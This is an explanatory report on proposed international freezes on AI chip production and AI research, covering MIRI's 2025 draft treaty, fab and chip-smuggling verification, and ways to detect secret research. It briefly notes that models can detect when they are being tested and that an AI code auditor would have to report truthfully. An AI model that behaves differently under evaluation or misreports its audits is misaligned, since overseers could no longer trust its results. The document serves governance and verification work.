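# Freezing chip factories and freezing AI research: what can be verified and who gains by cheating

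## What each freeze would forbid and why they are proposed together

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would freeze both hardware and research. A hardware freeze would halt improvements to the chips used to train and run AI systems, or growth in their supply. A research freeze would ban research that makes AI more capable or achieves the same capability with fewer chips. Supporters mostly fear that AI much smarter than people would escape human control, and they want to postpone such AI until someone knows how to build it safely.

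An outsider can see far more of chip-making than of AI research. In 2011 Intel began work on Fab 42, a leading-edge fab (a factory for the most advanced chips). According to Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay on chip factories as a point of control, the project required the largest land-based crane in the world, delivered in pieces on about 250 trucks, along with 24,000 tons of steel reinforcing bar and about 10.5 million hours of labour. By contrast, a small team with an idea for training AI models more cheaply could test it on two servers with a total of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft of such an agreement so far, estimates that those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university lab has about that much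 hardware.

Under an agreement covering both areas, inspectors could check the freeze on chip factories fairly well but may hardly be able to check the freeze on AI research. Whether the agreement could hold and who would gain by breaking it depend first on what each freeze forbids.

### Compute, efficiency and their product

Compute is the computing power available for training, running or experimenting on AI systems. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. They often measure a stock of chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, such as a better network design or a better way of choosing training data.

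Effective compute puts the two together:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute and A is the efficiency of the methods developers use on it, set to 1 on some starting date. A developer with 1,000 chips and methods twice as efficient roughly matches a rival who has 2,000 of the same chips and the old methods.

Suppose a freeze holds C constant while A triples every year, about the historical rate that the 2025 draft assumes. Effective compute would be 3 times its starting value after one year, 9 times after two and 27 times after three. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train on the day of the freeze would take about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP three years later. Freezing only the methods would also let effective compute grow. If A stood still and C doubled every year, effective compute would be eight times larger after three years.

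The formula simplifies in two ways. Efficiency is not really one number, since some methods help only at large scale. C and A are also linked, because researchers use compute to find and test better methods, so a freeze on chips might slow A as well. The threefold rate comes from years when compute was growing fast, and it could be lower once compute stopped growing.

### What a freeze could mean

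"Hardware freeze" has at least three meanings, and they hold C down to very different degrees.

- No better chips. Designers and fabs stop improving the product, but fabs go on making today's designs and companies may build more fabs. C can grow as fast as buyers will pay for it. Only the gains in speed, price and electricity use per chip come to an end.
- No new leading-edge fabs. The existing plants keep running, so the world gets roughly the same number of new chips each year, plus whatever engineers can still squeeze out of the production lines they have.
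- No growth in chip output. Governments cap the number of chips, or the total computing power, that fabs may produce in a year, wherever and however the fabs make them.

Even a cap on output would not stop C from growing at first, because each year's chips add to the existing stock. Suppose output doubled every year until the freeze and every chip lasts five years. On the day of the freeze, the world's stock would equal about 1.9 years of production at the current rate. It would keep rising for four more years, to five years' worth, when retirements would match new production. C would therefore grow 2.6-fold even if everyone obeyed the cap. To stop this growth immediately, an agreement would have to halt AI chip production or limit it to replacements.

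A research freeze is just as ambiguous.

- No experiments. Nobody may do the work, in public or in private. If everyone complied, A would stay where it is.
- No publication. Researchers may go on working but may not share what they find. Each laboratory then has its own value of A, and outsiders lose the papers from which they could have estimated it.
- No use of new methods. Developers may train large models only with techniques on an approved list. Knowledge can still accumulate, but the models that people actually train under the rules do not benefit from it. If the agreement collapsed, the whole backlog would be ready for use.

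### The 2025 draft

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council on which each holds a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections and update the definitions.

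The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission and file no report.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must submit their code and data beforehand, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
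- Further training of a model that already exists is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly to allow for algorithmic progress, which they expected to make models trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement took effect.

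Limits on chips make the limits on training enforceable. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The cutoff of 16 follows from the training thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. A cluster of that size could legally stay undeclared, and it would reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the upper one. These times assume that training methods stay as they are. With methods three times as efficient, the same chips could do the equivalent of the two-year run in eight months.

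Inspectors would monitor new chips from the fab until they were installed in a declared facility. Production that inspectors could not track would stop. Otherwise fabs could continue making AI chips, because the drafters want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The Executive Council could cap yearly output at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest expansion. The draft does not ban new fabs outright, but any transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need the consent of both leading powers. It includes a complete ban on producing AI chips only as a fallback, in case monitoring chips and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

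The firmest part of the hardware freeze, the ban on better chips, stands in Article VIII together with the research freeze. That article restricts four kinds of work:

- improvements in training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required;
- methods for training across scattered machines that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the thresholds;
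- advances in the fabrication of AI chips or their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort such work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research. Governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory and could not fund, teach, host or publish it. The draft also covers the use of techniques, through a list of approved ones. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

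What the research freeze would forbid depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Twelve improvements of 10 percent each multiply to slightly more than a threefold gain, a full year of progress at the assumed rate, yet none of the twelve looks dramatic alone. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a stricter version of the text. Its Article VIII covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that raises their capabilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI. It also covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The stricter wording includes small improvements, but also a great deal of ordinary software engineering.

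### Why neither half suffices alone

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their basic reason for proposing it anyway is that capabilities depend on the product of C and A, so they can grow as long as either factor can. A research freeze without limits on chips would leave developers free to train larger models by known methods, which produced much of the progress up to 2025. They give three reasons why limits on chips would also be insufficient without a research freeze.

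One is the steady gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must find. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of average progress in one step. Governments would see a steady threefold decline weakening the agreement and could tighten it, but a jump might give them little warning.

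The remaining reason is that an entirely different approach to AI might work with far less compute than present methods need. This possibility is more serious than the other two because tracking chips would then accomplish little, and the plan would depend almost entirely on the research freeze, which is harder for inspectors to check. The drafters acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on the present way of building AI. In 2025 they thought it would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon.

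The arithmetic in the draft's case for pairing the freezes is sound. How urgent the pairing is depends on how fast A would grow with C held down, and the draft assumes A would keep growing at its historical rate.

Pairing the freezes also has practical benefits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the plan works mainly through hardware. Chip inspections can then help enforce the research freeze. An inspector who finds an unapproved technique in the code of a large training run has evidence that somebody did forbidden research. The ban on better chips in turn helps keep inspections effective, because a data centre with more efficient chips draws less power and is harder to notice.

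### Where the idea came from

The proposal to freeze hardware is the older of the two. Anthony Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster processors in writings from 2009 to 2012. He reasoned that a small team of programmers anywhere might complete an intelligent machine, while advanced chips require large investments and many kinds of specialist. He later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

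Gwern independently identified the same weakness. Gwern argued that governments could slow Moore's law, the long-running trend of chips becoming rapidly more powerful for their price, by regulating chip factories, because so few companies can afford to build them. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre scale, but only five could do so at 22 or 20 nanometres, the most advanced in 2012. Gwern was mainly concerned with the simulation of whole human brains, which would take enormous computing power. Slower hardware would make AI based on clever software more likely to come first, while slowing both hardware and software might only postpone everything. A hardware-only limit suited Gwern's purpose because it would steer progress towards better algorithms, but that effect is a defect in an agreement meant to stop AI of every kind.

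Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, dealt with the defect differently in a 2023 essay for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, to be lowered over the years to offset more efficient algorithms. C has to fall as fast as A rises, so if A triples every year, the ceiling must fall by two thirds every year. This rule needs no research ban, but whoever sets the ceiling has to know A. If a developer keeps a better method secret, the ceiling is too high for that developer by the amount of the hidden gain. The 2025 draft keeps the movable ceiling and adds the research freeze. Its technical body can change the thresholds. In an emergency, it can do so for thirty days without the Council's approval. It would also monitor permitted training runs, partly to learn how far methods have advanced despite the ban.

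All versions of the plan need both Washington and Beijing, and Gwern considered Chinese consent a remote possibility. As of December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue on "super intelligence" that covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). They also have an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

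## How a breach of a chip factory freeze would be noticed

A government would need several years, tens of billions of dollars and machines that only one company sells to build a forbidden leading-edge fab. Its rivals would have most of those years to notice. Inspectors would find it harder to detect an existing fab making more or better chips than before, or a new chip design that exists only as a file.

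### How few fabs there are to watch

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Samsung and Intel make most of the rest. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the memory industry.

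TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, where it has one fab producing four-nanometre chips and plans five more. That is $27.5 billion per fab, a slight overestimate because the total also covers packaging plants and a research centre. A new fab takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, largely because it needs clean rooms to keep out dust, a speck of which can ruin a chip. Once running, a large leading-edge fab draws on the order of 100 megawatts of electricity.

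The most advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even after the expansion planned for 2027, ASML would make few enough that an inspectorate could keep a file on each one. It recorded sales of 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report. *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026) puts its capacity for 2026 at about 65 machines of the standard type. ASML plans to add 30 percent in 2027, which would make about 85 a year, and is considering another 30 percent for 2028. In October 2026 customers were still raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

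### From the decision to the first chips

The earliest signs of a secret fab would come from people. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and think a country could hardly build state-of-the-art chip production without them. Intelligence services could notice when such engineers change employers or move abroad, and an agreement could add regular interviews and protection for whistleblowers. This evidence is ambiguous, since an engineer may leave TSMC simply for better pay.

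Once construction began, commercial satellites could photograph the site in detail finer than a metre (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). In 2025 the *Financial Times* used satellite images to follow several months of construction at Huawei's chip plants in Shenzhen, according to IBS Electronics' *Satellite Data Reveals Huawei's Chip Manufacturing Plans* (2025). Images can also expose false statements. At two large data centre sites, in Ajman and Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists found that activity did not always match what the companies had announced (*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*). But analysts can struggle to tell one big industrial building from another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on large-scale AI computing,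 classes satellite images as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

The site also needs electricity and water. A new load of 100 megawatts would attract attention, but it wouldn't identify a fab, because a data centre could draw as much. About 77,000 H100s draw that amount, by Scher and Thiergart's figures, and around 500 data centres worldwide have capacities above 10 megawatts. Water use is more distinctive, because fabs rinse their wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, with millions of litres of very pure water a day and need large plants to purify it and treat the waste.

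Tool deliveries are stronger evidence than any of this. If governments count every EUV machine that leaves ASML and find each one again at a declared fab, no undeclared fab can have one. A diverted machine would also leave a known customer short, because customers had already booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027, its chief executive said in July 2026, according to a news report carried by Euronext. ASML's finance chief also told reporters that ASML's expansion allowed for a new customer, Terafab, which Elon Musk is building in Texas, so the industry knew of this buyer while the fab was still under construction. A country that wanted to make its own EUV machines would have to replace much of ASML's supply chain, which includes 5,100 companies according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

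Chipmakers can also produce fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as China's largest foundry, SMIC, does. ASML sold 279 DUV systems in 2025, almost six times its EUV total. Chinese buyers bought 33 percent of all the systems it sold that year, down from 41 percent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If a freeze covered these older processes, inspectors would have to track far more machines, many of which Chinese fabs already own.

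Even if a secret fab reached production, its processors would need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to become usable AI chips. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on one base, and nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's technology for it. The government behind the fab would have to get the memory and packaging from companies that inspectors already know, or build more secret plants.

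Several weak signs can together make a breach likely to be noticed. Suppose outsiders had a 40 percent chance of recognising each of five signs: recruitment, construction, utilities, tools and output. If the chances were independent, outsiders would have about an 8 percent chance (0.6^5) of missing all five, and so a 92 percent chance of noticing at least one. The chances are in fact linked, which makes detection less likely, because a state that is good at keeping one secret is probably good at keeping others. But building takes several years, so analysts can look at the same site many times.

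Scher and Thiergart conclude that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult", and that tracking key machines could probably prevent covert production for years. The main doubt is whether someone could find a new way to make AI chips without huge fabs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, finds this unlikely in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Scher and Thiergart worry that highly capable AI could help someone find such a method. The industry's history does little to settle that worry, because earlier engineers didn't have that help.

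### What inspectors would add

The methods described so far can be used without the suspect's permission and without on-site inspections. Wasil and colleagues use the arms control term "national technical means" for such methods, which include satellites, thermal imaging, customs data, financial intelligence, power monitoring and whistleblowers. An agreement can make them work better, for instance by forbidding countries to interfere with each other's satellites.

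Inspecting the inside of a fab requires permission. In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker describes three routes to secret chip production and ways to detect each.

- A declared fab reports less output than it has. Inspectors can put meters on the machines or the power supply, compare purchases of materials with reported production, and check what leaves through the gates.
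- A declared fab contains undeclared machines. Inspectors can search for them, compare the building with its floor plans and look for deliveries of machines or parts.
- A country runs an undeclared fab. Intelligence services can look for construction and governments can audit the sales of fab suppliers. Challenge inspections, which are visits to nearly any suspected location, can then settle a suspicion.

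Baker modelled the gate checks on Cold War practice. The United States and the Soviet Union each posted 30 monitors near missile assembly plants in the other's territory, three plants in all. The monitors watched the perimeter and examined anything big enough to hold a banned missile, but did not enter the plants. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so the same method at a fab would mean examining ordinary freight, and the meters inside would matter more. Nuclear inspectors can also use a cloth to pick up distinctive particles scattered by uranium enrichment, but Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

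Baker estimates that a combination of production meters, searches for undeclared machines, spot checks on chips and a waiting period before owners scrap old ones could detect an attempted violation at least 90 percent of the time. Baker bases this estimate on an analogy with nuclear inspections, which have a long record. Nobody has run a comparable system at a working fab, where the owner would also worry that inspectors might learn its trade secrets.

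### More and better chips from the same building

A ban on new fabs would not stop chip output from growing. According to CNAS, TSMC went from using about 70 percent of its capacity for three-nanometre chips in early 2025 to nearly all of it by the end of the year, and at times ran machines beyond their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. Going from 70 to 100 percent yields 43 percent more chips from the same building. ASML also upgraded many machines at customers' sites in 2025 to make them more productive, and AI companies got more chips by outbidding phone makers and others for production slots. All three changes leave the outside of a fab looking much the same.

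An inspector who has been inside a fab can at least set an upper limit on its output. Wasil and colleagues suggest working from basic facts such as floor area or the number of lithography machines. Suppose a fab has ten EUV machines, each of which exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time. In a month of 730 hours, they make about 1.02 million exposures. If every wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the fab can finish at most about 51,000 wafers a month. Faster machines or a process with fewer exposures would raise the limit, so the inspector also needs to know about machine upgrades and the number of exposures per wafer. The limit covers chips of every kind, so somebody has to see which products the wafers carry to know how many are AI chips.

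A better process is harder to notice than extra output. Engineers refine it step by step on equipment they already have, and much of the work resembles the routine tuning that keeps any fab productive. The improvement shows clearly only in the chips. SMIC's fab was well known and under American export controls, but the proof that it had made seven-nanometre chips without EUV machines came from a phone already on sale. In September 2023 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro and found a processor SMIC had made this way. Many officials in Washington had not expected SMIC to manage this in volume so soon.

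Inspectors with access could find such an advance earlier by taking sample wafers partway through production and measuring them. That would work for a ban on producing chips with better processes, but a ban on the research itself is harder to check, because the same test wafer might be used to reduce defects or to develop the next generation.

### What a foundry or a teardown can reveal about a design

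Better manufacturing explains less of the past gain in AI chips than one might expect. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke the gain down at the 2023 Hot Chips conference. Over about ten years, the performance of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models had risen roughly a thousandfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats, with fewer bits per number | 16 |
| More powerful instructions, each doing more of the arithmetic | 12.5 |
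| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 |
| Skipping some of the multiplications by zero | 2 |

The factors multiply to 1,000, and without the manufacturing gain they still multiply to 400. By this count, a freeze on manufacturing processes alone would have allowed most of the improvement. Dally works for a chip designer, and the division between process and design gains is partly an accounting choice, because denser processes gave designers room for extra circuits. The largest gain is also hard to repeat, because designers have already gone from 32 bits per number to eight or even four, leaving few to remove. Still, a freeze that ignored design would miss a major source of growth in compute.

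A new chip design is at first only a set of computer files, which no satellite or customs officer will notice. To have the chip made, the designers must send the layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry has to know the chip's size and geometry, who ordered it and how many wafers the customer wants. It turns the layout into masks, the stencils through which lithography machines print each layer. If an agreement had a list of permitted designs, inspectors could compare each new set of masks with that list before production began. Scher and Thiergart propose a related check for security features that a treaty might require in chips. A small group of experts from each country would study the designs under strict confidentiality, then test randomly chosen chips to confirm that they matched the designs.

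Inspectors can easily tell that a chip's layout has changed, but companies revise designs for many innocent reasons. Finding out whether a change makes the chip better at AI may take expert analysis or a test of the finished product.

Foundry records would also help with counting. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC holds records of every AI chip it has made. An insider could alter these records, so Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic hash of them now. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. It would reveal nothing about customers, and it would date from before any dispute, when TSMC had less reason to falsify the records.

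An independent laboratory that has a chip can measure its speed and power use, identify its memory, and open the package to photograph the circuits layer by layer, all without the foundry's help. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, describe X-ray inspection and destructive reverse engineering as accurate but slow and expensive. They were studying tampering with microcontrollers, which are much simpler than an H100. For a freeze, the time and expense are tolerable because a single chip can show that a forbidden design exists. Obtaining that chip is harder, because a government may never sell the chips it makes for its own use.

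### Chips already sold

Monitoring fabs does little to track chips that have already left them. Barnett, who works at MIRI, judges that tracking new production is "considerably easier" than tracking chips that companies have already sold. New chips come from a few places, where inspectors can register them before they ship. Existing chips number in the millions, and nobody has kept a central register of where they went.

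Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which would help inspectors. Barnett is concerned about the rest, because even a small share of a large stock of chips can be enough for a big training run. Some chips are in military sites that governments may refuse to open, and governments that expect a freeze might stockpile chips beforehand.

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because searching for the buildings that hold missing chips is less reliable. Scher and Thiergart think such a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but would be unreliable for smaller ones. From a distance, a building full of AI chips looks much like one full of ordinary computers.

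American export controls are a real-world test of how well governments can control where chips go after sale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

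Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first was based on diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which described about 282,000 H100 equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about 25 percent of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The median estimate was 530,000 H100 equivalents.

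Epoch AI based its other estimate on resale inside China, where trading in these chips is legal and sellers need buyers to be able to find them. Following an earlier CNAS estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in 2024, between 38 and 150, by roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on diversion.

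The agreement between the two results is only moderately reassuring, because both ranges are very wide. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is not based on direct measurement. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, in which the authorities catch about a quarter and a third of cases respectively. Even so, the public allegations alone describe smuggling on a large scale. Most of them concern chips that a known company made and sold to an identifiable buyer, and that investigators lost track of after the sale.

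Breaches of a treaty could be easier to detect than breaches of export controls, because both the United States and China would have obligations under it. At present, the United States has no inspectors in Chinese data centres, and China has no duty to help enforce American law. Governments could also track new chips from the fab onwards. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in Semiconductor Engineering, reports that companies sometimes had employees watch a production run and accompany the crates to their destination, but that this method is expensive and hard to apply to millions of chips. American authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments, according to I-Connect007. The White House and both houses of Congress have proposed requiring American chipmakers to build in location checks.

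Once chips are on a register, inspectors can detect missing ones by checking a small random sample. If m of the N registered chips are missing and inspectors ask to see n chips chosen at random, the chance that they pick none of the missing ones is about (1 − m/N)^n. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one, n must be about 2.3 × N/m. With 20 million registered chips, inspectors need to see about 460 if 100,000 are missing and 46,000 if 1,000 are missing. Baker made the same kind of calculation for a stock of 2.5 billion chips and found that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year to detect 100,000 missing ones, or 580,000 a year to detect 10,000.

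The arithmetic applies only to registered chips. Sampling won't find chips that went missing before registration, which may include the hundreds of thousands that smugglers had moved by 2025. Foundry records could show how many chips should exist, so inspectors could work out how many are unregistered, but not where they are.

### What inspectors could certify

Governments could verify with fair confidence that nobody had built a new leading-edge fab if they had satellites, ASML's delivery records and the right to conduct challenge inspections. To verify a cap on output, they would need meters and inspectors inside every declared fab. If they also had access to masks and sample wafers, they could check that those fabs were making no better chips than the agreement allowed. They still could not rule out improved designs that engineers keep on a computer, or a better process that a fab has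 learned but does not yet use. They also could not account for the unregistered chips, which would become more useful with every advance in training methods that their owners could obtain.

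## How a breach of a research freeze would be noticed

An AI experiment can fit in one room and finish in an afternoon, so the satellite images and delivery records that would expose a secret chip factory are of little use against secret research. Inspectors would have to look for the researchers, their chips, and what they write down or tell each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which MIRI describes as early work, lists 28 ways to do this. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the 2025 draft agreement.

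Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own data centres. A known company such as OpenAI might break the freeze while mostly obeying the law. Academics with little money might continue their research out of conviction. Inspectors can demand access to the company, but they may not know that a secret project exists.

### What research needs and what it leaves behind

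The people involved would leave the most evidence. Someone who can improve a leading AI model has usually worked for an AI company, published papers or spoken at conferences, so governments can list these people before any breach. As with chip engineers, a new employer or a move abroad might then prompt questions. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview such researchers and track their employment. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and in touch with colleagues abroad.

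Researchers also have to run experiments, because most ideas fail. Scher cites Google engineers who say that many ideas that do well in a small test fail in a large one. Some of the most important past advances were also compute-dependent innovations, meaning that their benefit appears or grows only at large scale. A project trying to push the frontier therefore needs more chips over time, which makes it easier to notice. It may also produce a model that is better than its declared training would explain. Testing such a model would give inspectors a reason to investigate but not proof, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a training run will make a model, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

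Chips draw power, give off heat and cost money to buy or rent, so large clusters are easier to notice than small ones. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think finding fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. That is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart's limit of 50,000 chips, but early experiments use far fewer chips than either estimate. According to a count that Scher cites, about half the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 equivalents. Eight H100s draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

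Records are more useful once inspectors have a suspect. Researchers keep notes, code and logs because they would otherwise lose track of their experiments. Inspectors can find this material with a search warrant, but they first have to know where to search.

Communication can reveal a project earlier. People who reject the ban on principle may publish their results or organise meetings, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already reads the open scientific literature for similar clues. A secret state project would publish nothing, and its silence would not stand out because everyone else would have stopped publishing under the ban too. Intelligence services would have to rely on intercepted messages, payments and informants.

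### A small profession

People often picture ideas as something that anyone can have anywhere, which would make a research freeze hopeless. The number of people who advance the frontier is in fact fairly small. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the reports on six leading models:

| Model | Developer | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
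| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |

The total is 2,708, rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such lists. The critical group is probably smaller, perhaps a few hundred people. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

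Wider definitions include many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands are relevant to frontier development. A government could keep in touch with a group of that size. For example, a hundred interviewers could see 20,000 researchers once a year if each interviewer held 200 interviews.

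A ban would also leave fewer people doing the research. Scher's informal guess is that if frontier research became a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, companies fear prosecution, and investors would put their money elsewhere. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain that took a year before the ban would take ten years at 10 percent of the effort and a hundred years at 1 percent.

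Together, the two estimates make a research freeze look much less hopeless. Many people can understand a published idea, but far fewer can produce the next one and prove that it works at scale, and most of them work for employers who obey the law.

Both estimates are uncertain. Scher calls the guess about effort speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. Progress may not fall in proportion to effort, because the people who continue might be unusually able. A criminal law would also do little to deter researchers whose own government had hired them to break the agreement. The count covers only people who work on today's kind of AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind, and those researchers may never have worked at a leading company.

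### The 28 methods

Scher groups the methods by what inspectors would examine, then ranks the methods within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Five of the 28 methods would help prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Methods | Among the strongest | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers and intelligence work | Ready |
| Declared laboratories | 12 | Automated review of code | Tools exist, but inspectors cannot yet be sure that they cover everything |
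| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on what the chips train and run | Mostly needs development |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing models that can do AI research | Nobody can yet prove what a model is unable to do |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could start using both almost immediately. One model for rewards is the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues would add asylum for informants and their families, safe travel documents, and a rule that no confidentiality contract can forbid reporting. They hope people inside a secret project might come forward out of their own fear of superintelligence. They are more hesitant about cash, because a government could see it as a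 bribe to betray one's country.

Intelligence services have searched for hidden weapons programmes for decades, but AI research would be a harder target because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. Scher would also use lie detectors, but would treat a bad result only as a reason to look further. Scientists have not established that lie detectors work as a screening tool.

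If a tip pointed to a particular building, inspectors would need to get in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right. The 2025 draft has a similar procedure, under which the host country must open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory in the Executive Council, so the procedure is weakest against the two countries most able to run a secret project.

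Declared laboratories are companies and institutes that admit to working close to the forbidden area and accept monitoring. For these, Scher prefers to have an AI system read all their code, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. The system would look for signs of banned work, such as a new training algorithm, and report only what it found, so that human inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes. For a treaty, inspectors would also have to know that the system had reviewed every piece of code and that nobody had tricked it. The system would also have to be able to recognize banned work and report it truthfully.

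Human auditors could work alongside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Laboratories could also register their research plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also leave deliberate violators with no excuse. The cheapest method is to have several employees in different departments sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Governments could introduce this immediately, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent cheater.

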